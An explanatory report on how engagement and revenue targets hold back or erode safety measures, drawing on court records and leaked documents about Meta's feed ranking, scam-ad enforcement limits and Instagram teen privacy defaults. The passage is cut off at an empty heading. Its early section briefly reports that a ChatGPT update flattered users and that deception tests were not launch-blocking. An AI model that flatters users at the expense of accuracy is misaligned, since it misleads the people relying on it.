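# How Engagement and Revenue Pressure Erodes Safety Constraints in Consumer AI Products

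## How safeguards come to compete with usage and revenue

Social networks, games, companion apps (products built around a continuing relationship with an AI character) and AI assistants such as ChatGPT all depend on people coming back. Their makers track how often people return and how much they spend, and use those figures to decide what to build. These companies also adopt safeguards, which are any rules, defaults, filters, staffing decisions or training choices meant to prevent harm to users or others. Examples include daily time limits, age checks and training a chatbot to point a suicidal user to a crisis line.

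Many safeguards reduce use, sometimes on purpose. In a presentation from May 2020, staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, drew an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". The slide later became trial evidence and appears in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). By the company's own reckoning, then, anyone at Instagram who proposed sending teenagers fewer notifications was proposing to lower a metric it tracked. Such a proposal can be rejected even if nobody wants harm, because the drop in use shows up within days as a precise figure, while there is often no measure of the benefit.

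### How a product change reaches users

Work on a product change often starts when management asks a team to raise an engagement metric, such as time spent, messages sent or daily active users (the number of distinct people who use a product on a given day). Another common target is retention, the share of users who come back after a set interval, such as a day or a week. Lee (2026) reported in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceded in sworn pretrial testimony that he had at first set employees goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on the platform. He added that the company had focused on other metrics for most of the last ten years. In a Los Angeles trial, a plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rises from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg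 defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, though how good a proxy it is remains in dispute.

The team then builds candidate versions and compares them in an A/B test, an experiment that shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and measures what they do. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the change. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests every day. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, one small change, a new title layout, raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, as Kohavi recounts in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

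AI companies work in much the same way. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers train a candidate and score it on prepared tests of mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff talk to it and judge whether it feels right. It also has to pass safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. OpenAI then gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Finally, people weigh the results and decide whether to launch it.

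In simplified form, the launch rule is to choose the version with the highest engagement among those that pass the safety checks. Let E(v) be the engagement that version v produces, and let H₁(v), H₂(v) and so on be the harms the company measures. Among the versions for which no Hⱼ(v) exceeds its present level by more than a tolerance εⱼ, the company picks the one with the largest E(v). Companies seldom apply the rule this mechanically, and people can overrule it, but written launch rules are similar.

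*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the framework that Spotify uses. Broadly, a change is recommended for launch if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric holds. A guardrail metric is a measure that a product change may not worsen beyond a set limit, and it need not concern safety. In the paper's worked example, the success metric is minutes of music played, and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. A company can also require every experiment to show that it does not harm important business measures. A safety change that lowers usage then fails the test, so the guardrail protects revenue by blocking safety work.

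### Where the rule lets harm through

The safety half of the rule covers only the harms that somebody has thought to measure, so no version fails for causing an unmeasured harm. When OpenAI released a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, it had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The company added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its baseline safety tests only after October of that year, when it announced the change in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

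Measuring a harm may still not be enough, because serious harms are often rare. Suppose a company gives 20,000 users the current version of a chatbot and another 20,000 a new one. The share who return the next day is 40% with the current version and 42% with the new one. Suppose also that a serious harm affects 7 in 10,000 users of the current version, and that the new version raises this rate by a quarter. The standard error in the table is the typical difference that chance alone would produce between two such groups.

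| | Current version | New version | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 8,000 | 8,400 | 400 | about 98 | about 4 |
| Users harmed (expected) | 14 | 17.5 | 3.5 | about 5.6 | about 0.6 |

A retention gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand tests. The extra harm affects three or four people, which is well within the ordinary variation between groups of this size. An analyst would correctly report a clear gain in retention and no significant change in harm. The company would need roughly 400,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in harm at the usual 5% significance level.

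The figure of 7 in 10,000 is realistic. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the estimate does not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to them. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, an essay on data science at such companies, puts that at 560,000 people. If a change that looked harmless when the company tested it on 20,000 people raised that number by 25%, it would add another 140,000.

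The example also favors the company because it assumes that analysts identify every case correctly. OpenAI compares identifying these cases to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users, it would produce about 200 false alarms in each group, compared with 14 real cases.

The tolerances are another weakness because people set them and can change them. Much also depends on the burden of proof. Under Spotify's guardrail test, a change fails unless the data rule out a worsening beyond the permitted margin. Schultzberg and colleagues also describe a deterioration test, which a change passes unless the data show a significant worsening. The hypothetical chatbot would easily pass the deterioration test but struggle to pass the guardrail test. Even if both groups had exactly 14 cases,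 the company could rule out only increases above about 60%, so it would have to run far larger tests, block nearly every change or accept a margin of about 60%.

A company can also move a threshold without changing a number, by deciding which tests can block a launch and which only inform it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track overall progress than to block launches, and promised to treat such problems as launch-blocking from then on.

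Some harms appear after the test ends. A dependence on a product may take months to form, and few product teams want to wait that long. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied the same problem in Google's search advertising, where the effect during an experiment did not always predict the effect once users had adapted. People who saw poor ads learned to ignore ads. The research led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search by 50%. Facebook's analysts, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), found a similar pattern with notifications. Sending only the few most relevant ones reduced usage at first, but by the end of a year-long experiment, the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

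A short test can exaggerate how much a safeguard reduces usage or revenue, and it can also miss the harm the safeguard prevents. Facebook keeps a holdout group of users who get none of the tested changes, which lets it measure their combined effect over a longer period, as Collis describes. A holdout group helps with a slow harm only if someone measures that harm in it, but the Google and Facebook studies tracked ad clicks, satisfaction and usage.

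### Four forms of erosion

A company can put usage or revenue ahead of a safeguard at any stage. It may never build the safeguard, or it may delay it, perhaps for years, while staff ask for another test or a cheaper design. It may weaken an existing safeguard, for instance by letting teenagers dismiss a time limit that previously only a parent could lift. It may also remove a safeguard entirely.

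When a company removes a safeguard, outsiders can date the change and compare the product before and after. A safeguard that was never built leaves no trace in the product, and the only record of it may be a proposal in the company's files, so this case is the easiest to overlook.

Erosion does not establish its own motive, either. Zuckerberg lifted a temporary Instagram ban on cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. Asked about it under oath, he cited users' freedom to express themselves and said he had seen no clear evidence of harm, Lee reported. That is a removal, but attributing it to engagement would take further evidence that usage entered into the decision. (Meta has since agreed to ban cosmetic procedure filters for under-18s, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).)

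### What the revenue model changes

Which safeguards come under pressure depends on how the company makes its money. If it sells advertising, more time in the product means more room for ads, so the most exposed safeguards are those that shorten or interrupt use. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). However, Google's decision to halve its mobile ads suggests that revenue depends less on the number of ads than it appears to.

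Subscribers pay the same fee whether they use an AI assistant for ten minutes a month or a hundred hours, and heavy users cost more to serve, so the company has less reason to prolong sessions. It still has a strong incentive to get subscribers to renew and to make free users like the product enough to start paying. The safeguards most at risk are therefore those that make the product less pleasant, such as refusals, corrections, and a cooler tone.

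A free game makes money when players buy things in it. Playing time matters mainly as an opportunity to sell, and the safeguards that come under pressure are those around spending, such as confirmation steps, refunds and parental approval.

Young companies may depend largely on investment, and if investors are paying for growth, user numbers matter to these companies as revenue does to others. Such a company can want another million users even if it loses money on each of them, and an age check that turns some of them away puts its next funding round at risk. Many companies combine two or more of these business models, and the pressures add up.

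### How strong the evidence is

Companies rarely publish their launch decisions. Much of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, leaks and occasional public apologies, which are not equally reliable.

Findings by a court or regulator rank highest as evidence, because someone with no stake in the outcome has heard both sides. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta had built features to maximise engagement and time spent, particularly for teenagers, and that its platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis in the state (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). That March, a Los Angeles jury had decided that Meta and YouTube designed their platforms to hook young users (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

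Higher courts can still overturn such findings. Meta is appealing the Los Angeles verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and KANW (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general told reporters the appeal process there could take "months, if not years". It also matters whether a sentence quoted from a judgment is the judge's own conclusion or recorded testimony. Biedscheid's findings, for example, record an expert witness's testimony that people inside Meta considered autoplay and endless scroll to be dark patterns, meaning designs that lead people to choices they would not make if informed and unhurried.

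A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as a binding order, usually without an admission of wrongdoing, so it is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a court's finding. Meta and a coalition of states reached one worth up to about $17 billion on August 26, 2026, eight days after their trial began. Its court-enforceable terms require Meta to limit teenagers by default to two hours a day on its apps. Meta denies the allegations, according to PPC Land. In June the judge had found factual disputes over deception and harmful design, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), but the case settled before those disputes were tried.

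Zuckerberg's admission about time-spent goals and OpenAI's about its missing test are credible as far as they go, because a company has little reason to invent facts against itself. The company's own explanation of what it admitted calls for more caution.

Internal documents quoted by an opponent are weaker evidence than admissions. Many become public through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The states' case against Meta relied heavily on such material, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Accounts by unnamed staff are weaker still because readers cannot check who is speaking or what that person saw, although agreement among several people helps. An unsupported allegation, such as a line in a complaint that cites no document, is evidence only that someone was willing to make the claim.

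Another reason to read internal documents cautiously is that plaintiffs' lawyers search a large body of papers and quote the ones that help their case, so the public sees a selected sample. A damning email establishes that somebody wrote it and when, but unquoted papers may show how many colleagues disagreed and what the company did next. On notifications, New Mexico's lawyers put into evidence the Instagram slide linking fewer notifications to less time spent, while Meta's analysts chose to publish the Facebook experiment in which fewer notifications led to more time spent after a year. Both documents are probably accurate, but neither side had a reason to pick a typical one.

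## Facebook: ranking by reactions, and a revenue limit on removing scam advertisements

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed many of the company's internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Like the papers that plaintiffs' lawyers quote, these documents are only a selection of Facebook's records. They include memos by Facebook's own data scientists about a 2018 change to its News Feed, the scrolling page of posts where users spend most of their time.

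In 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less than before. Facebook responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which rewarded posts that got people to respond to one another. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced the change as a way to give people more contact with those they care about, and Zuckerberg said he expected time spent to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that training videos and memos also gave the drop in engagement as a reason. The two motives are compatible because, as an employee said in one of the videos, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

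### How the score worked

The metric gave each kind of interaction a fixed number of points, which Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* takes from an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") was worth 5, as was a reshare with no added text. An RSVP to an event was worth 15, though Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment was significant if it had roughly five or more different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

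The score is c × Σ wₖnₖ, where nₖ is the number of interactions of type k, wₖ is the points for that type, and c is the closeness multiplier. To rank a post before a user has responded to it, the algorithm has to predict the interactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that the algorithm could use more than 10,000 signals to make these predictions, and that other factors also raised or lowered a post's final score.

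Suppose an accurate report on a school budget and a post accusing one party of robbing schoolchildren each reach 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| Interaction | Points each | Accurate post | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 (100 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 6 (30 points) | 30 (150 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 4 (20 points) | 10 (50 points) |
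| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 15 (450 points) |
| Total | | 112 (210 points) | 75 (670 points) |

The divisive post gets a third fewer interactions than the other post but scores more than three times as high. Two thirds of its points come from 15 comments, and a five-word comment earns the same number of points whether it is an insult or a thank-you.

The closeness multiplier was a partial defense. If all the interactions on the divisive post came from strangers, its score would drop to 201, just below the accurate post's, assuming that friends' interactions count in full. But the multiplier would not discount friends' arguments.

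Facebook built the scale in little more than a month. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and estimated how much more people would post as a result. So the weights partly reflected which feedback led people to post more. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note mentions no survey about the content of the posts or comments.

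### What Facebook's researchers found

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, raised the number of daily users. According to a later internal note, it also raised revenue. Accounts differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz say it fell, but according to the note Metz cites, people spent longer looking at their feeds. In the summer of 2018, however, many users told Facebook's survey teams that their feeds had got worse.

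A memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation may not be causal, since upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments. Other data scientists found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more frequent on civic misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts.

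Some of the evidence came from people trying to get attention on the platform. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in 2018 that the change rewarded divisive material. In an internal report of April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they could not escape a cycle of negative campaigning. These complaints were consistent with what Facebook's analysts were finding in their own data, though politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed's chief executive had traffic to protect.

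### Which fixes went through

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the algorithm that ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020.

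Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. That April, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her message is the clearest evidence in the reported disclosures about ranking that an engagement metric limited a safeguard, because it includes the reason for the decision. However, this is Stepanov's account of the meeting, and Zuckerberg may have put it differently.

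The fix applied only to civic and health posts, so it missed civic posts that the software didn't recognize as civic. In an internal post about testing the wider change, Facebook staff noted that the civic classifier "does not have high coverage in many At-Risk countries". They planned to measure the change's effect on misinformation and inflammatory content, and also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions", even though MSI was the metric the change was meant to repair.

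The company's other main defense was demotion. When its system classified a post as harmful, Facebook could cut the post's score in half, which worked for an average post with a few hundred points. But scores had no upper limit, and in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few posts had reached a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved their scores.

The angry reaction took longest to fix. Facebook lowered all the emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018. In July 2019 staff proposed giving several of them, including "angry", the same weight as a like or no weight at all, but the company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that caution had prevailed "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". This decision looks different from Zuckerberg's condition on downstream MSI, since the recorded worry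 was about treating one emotion as worse than another.

In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero. Staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so reputation played some part in the decision. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their level of activity did not change, despite fears that it would fall. Facebook adjusted other weights in the same round, so the change to "angry" may not explain the whole reduction.

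The angry emoji was less important than headlines about this episode can make it seem. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook gave the same fivefold weight to all the new reactions, including "love". Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week against 63 billion likes. At five points each, they would have added only about 3% to the points from likes, although they were concentrated on the worst material. In the worked example, setting the angry reaction to zero lowers the divisive post's score by at most 150 points, from 670 to 520, which is still far ahead of the accurate post. The comments matter more, and in August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

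### Facebook's reply

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, so Facebook has a team to track down the problems. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since earlier ranking had also used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

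Two years later, Meta pointed to outside research on the 2020 US election. *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) cites four papers as adding to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. According to its title, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one of the papers found that reshares amplified political news but did not detectably affect people's beliefs or opinions. This counts against the stronger claims about Facebook and democracy, but it does not refute the internal findings about which posts the formula spread or the parties' own accounts of what they had started to write.

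### The scam-advertising documents

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. The articles later won a Pulitzer Prize and appear on the prize's website under *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta had projected that about $16 billion, or 10.1% of that year's revenue, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and dubious health products. The narrower category of scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them every day.

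Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. He said Meta later arrived at a lower number, but he declined to give it. Later accounts have tended to state the estimate with more certainty. For example, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, describes it as a fact that Meta knew.

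Meta's systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the documents show that the company banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. If the system accurately rates 100 advertisers at 94%, then 94 of them are frauds, but all 100 stay. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 frauds in place.

Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more for ads. Advertisers bid against each other for space, and Meta discounted the bids of those it suspected. In a hypothetical case where Meta counted only 70 cents of each dollar a suspect offered, a $10 bid would lose to an $8 bid from an advertiser it didn't suspect, and the suspect would have to offer more than $11.43 to win. The penalty drives some scammers away, but Meta earns more from each one that stays. Stone said that the aim was to make suspicious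 advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the policy cost Meta money overall, which weakens the argument that it was a way to profit from fraud.

### The revenue limit

A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters calculated this limit as about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote, and told staff to be cautious. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit.

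According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with higher legal risk. If Meta had lost the full price of each ad it blocked, the team could have removed about 4% of these ads by value before reaching the limit, and less if it made mistakes. In practice it could have removed more, because another advertiser usually buys the space a blocked ad would have filled.

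Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's plan to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 gives this some support, because that reduction is many times larger than the cap. Meta could have met the target and stayed within the cap only if honest advertising replaced or outgrew most of the lost revenue, or if much of the work fell outside the cap. But the manager's message suggests that the people doing the work treated the number as binding, whatever the finance department had meant by it.

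The documents on China also show revenue pressure, independently of that figure. Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut this to 9%. Managers then asked the team to pause, following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, and Meta later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to 16%. Stone told Reuters that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

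### Official action since the reports

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. The county alleges that Meta set up "guardrails" to block anti-scam work that cost too much (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over the ads. Meta calls that suit "unfounded" and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). All three suits draw on the documents Reuters published, so they add little independent evidence until a court tests the claims.

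On December 3, 2026, after its own investigation, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes remedies including advertiser verification. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest it. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be nearly $10 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. In its internal planning, Meta had expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads.

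### A flawed target and a price ceiling

The problem with the 2018 ranking change was in the engagement half of the launch rule, because Facebook's formula counted quarrels as successes. Misinformation could therefore increase without anyone deciding to accept more of it. A better formula can fix such a problem, perhaps with no downside, as with the angry reaction.

The scam-ad limit turns the rule around. Let x be the enforcement actions that a team takes, S(x) the scam advertising that remains, L(x) the revenue lost and R total revenue. The team's task is then to

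minimize S(x), subject to L(x) ≤ 0.0015 × R.

More accurate detection would help somewhat, since the team would waste less of its allowance on honest advertisers, but counting the victims more accurately would change nothing because the limit doesn't include their losses. Someone had weighed safety work against revenue and written down how much revenue the work could cost. Zuckerberg's condition on downstream MSI set a similar limit without a figure, so a company can have both problems at once.

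A government can raise the cost of leaving the ads up. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and chose to verify them only where the law required it. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, and Meta verified the advertisers before the deadline. Scam ads in Taiwan fell, but Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. An internal document from March 2025 says that the revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the same would apply to the harm.

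## Instagram: the delay in making teenagers' accounts private

Anyone can follow a public Instagram account and see its posts, but the owner of a private account approves each follower. Between 2019 and 2021, Meta repeatedly considered making teenagers' accounts private by default. Its growth team, which works to increase the number of users, kept forecasting how many Meta would lose by making the change. Staff had also estimated how much unwanted contact the change would prevent, whereas Meta had counted only its own losses when it set its limit on removing scam ads.

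Most of the evidence comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that six school districts filed in federal court that November in their suit against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The companies had asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial, and to prevent that, the districts had to show that important facts were in dispute. The districts' lawyers cite internal documents or sworn testimony for nearly every claim, but the account connecting the quotations is their own. Stone, Meta's spokesman, said at the time that the allegations relied on selective quotation.

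### The proposal and the growth forecasts

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a Meta executive, wrote in an email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that a stranger could look up a girl on the app, send her a message and start a conversation. "That is where all the bad stuff happens," he wrote. The following year, Instagram researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles for an hour each. Even private accounts protected people less than they expected, because strangers could still reach them through direct messages, tags and mentions. Almost all the participants thought younger users and new users should start with a private account.

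The researcher in charge recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default. Only people they were connected to would be able to tag them, mention them or add them to group messages. Meta asked its growth team how this would affect usage. Someone there replied that it would "likely smash engagement", and the company postponed the decision.

The researchers wanted a default because few people change their settings. The districts' lawyers cite these adoption rates for safeguards that users or their parents had to turn on themselves:

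| Optional safeguard | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% |
| Parental supervision on Instagram (November 2023 to March 2025) | 0.38% |
| "Take a Break" reminders | 0.45% |

In March 2020 researchers laid out two options for new teenage users. Instagram could make their accounts private by default, or it could invite them to choose a private account, which carried "less risk to engagement metrics". The growth team calculated that with a private default, Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. According to an internal presentation, the default would eliminate 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages.

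If both forecasts were right, Instagram would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for every teenager it lost. The ratio is rough, since the two estimates may not cover the same countries or kinds of account. The lawyers also overstate the second figure. They first describe the 5.4 million as unwanted interactions, but later multiply it by 365 and call the result 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". Some unwanted messages come from other teenagers or from spam accounts, and one 14-year-old in the Los Angeles interviews described a frightening exchange with what seemed to be a bot.

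That April, Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not create any new default settings of this kind. It then asked them to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". They wrote a note arguing that a private default would keep new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. Because they wrote it on request, after the decision, the note is poor evidence of why their managers decided as they did. The argument itself has some merit, since a teenager with an unusual hobby may well want strangers to find her.

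Meta again considered making teenagers' accounts private by default in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now". Only the growth team recommended waiting. It predicted that, after five years, the change would result in 2.2% fewer teenagers using the app each day, which one employee called "HUGE". Meta did not launch the default that year.

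According to one later internal message, "the growth impact was too high"; according to another, Meta had "scrapped" the idea "due to growth concerns". Together with the split between the teams, these messages are stronger evidence than Stepanov's single message about Zuckerberg's condition for the ranking fix. Growth may not have been the only consideration, because some staff doubted that the default would make anyone safer. A member of the growth team wrote that it "was never really about increasing safety", and an employee complained after the 2021 launch that it had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". Those metrics may have missed a benefit if they counted only violations of Meta's rules, since a stranger's message can be unwelcome without breaking any.

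### The partial change of 2021 and Teen Accounts

In March 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. It also introduced a private default that year, but only for new users under 16. When they signed up, they saw a screen that offered a public or a private account, with "private" already selected. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that a true default would have made the account private without asking. She said Meta knew its version would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of concerns about growth.

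One employee gave a less flattering reason for launching anything at all, writing that the change was "about looking good to regulators" so that they would not block the version of Instagram that Meta was then developing for children under 13. If so, Meta made the change to protect another plan for growth. This is only one person's opinion, and the lawyers do not name the employee.

In a July 2021 survey by Meta, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. In February 2022, staff found that adults were still sending half of the message requests that teenagers received, despite the block on messages from adults. The block did not cover people whose age Meta's software could not predict. It also let through senders who had given no age and senders outside the United States who claimed to be teenagers.

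Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and by the end of that year had extended the private default to existing teenage users. Teenagers can receive messages only from people they follow or are already connected to, and those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. This is close to what the researcher had recommended in 2019. These protections still depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, and one internal estimate was that 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults. The period for collecting documents closed before the districts could obtain Meta's assessments of how well Teen Accounts work.

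### Other claims from the brief

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. According to internal slides, people who gave up Facebook for a week in pilot tests reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction*, a 2025 press release from the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, extends this finding to Instagram, but the slide it quotes mentions only Facebook.

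Meta halted the project on the grounds that negative media coverage had biased the participants' answers. Stone later said that the method was flawed. Participants in such a study know whether they have quit, and someone who has read that Facebook is harmful may expect to feel better without it. But Meta could have foreseen this problem when it designed the experiment. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, also asked colleagues whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. The quoted documents do not show that anyone stopped the study to protect usage.

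Jayakumar also testified that an Instagram account could commit 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" before Meta suspended it for the 17th. The lawyers also cite an internal document, and describe the rule as applying to accounts engaged in the "trafficking of humans for sex", a narrower and more serious offense than solicitation. Stone replied that Meta now removes accounts as soon as it identifies them as trafficking people for sex. The internal document describes the area as "severely under-resourced", so the pressure here was probably the cost of staff rather than a fear of losing users.

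According to a less publicized exhibit, the guardrail metrics for Instagram's and Facebook's ranking algorithms allowed a change to worsen safety by up to 0.1% for users in general but by up to 0.24% for teenagers. Meta's expert witness conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. The gap may be statistical, since teenagers are a smaller group and their results vary more by chance. If that is why Meta set a wider margin, it accepted more harm to teenagers because it could measure their results less precisely.

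### The verdicts of 2026

The first juries to hear cases like these reached verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors awarded $6 million against Meta and Google together to a 20-year-old woman who said the companies had hooked her as a child. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial. Her suit was one of more than 1,600 making similar claims, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. In New Mexico, jurors set Meta's penalty at $375 million.

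New Mexico also argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order the responsible party to repair. In August, Judge Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, which brought the total ordered in the state to $942 million. His findings also cover Meta's chatbots. Neither case's outcome is final.

The court expected the states' trial in Oakland, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs, to last through October. A settlement on August 26 ended the trial before Zuckerberg testified or the jury reached a verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment the same day. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta admits no wrongdoing. The multistate deal is worth up to $17.1 billion. JURIST explains that news reports giving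 a total of $18 billion include Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion. The claims of school districts and individuals in the same litigation continue.

### What the consent judgment requires

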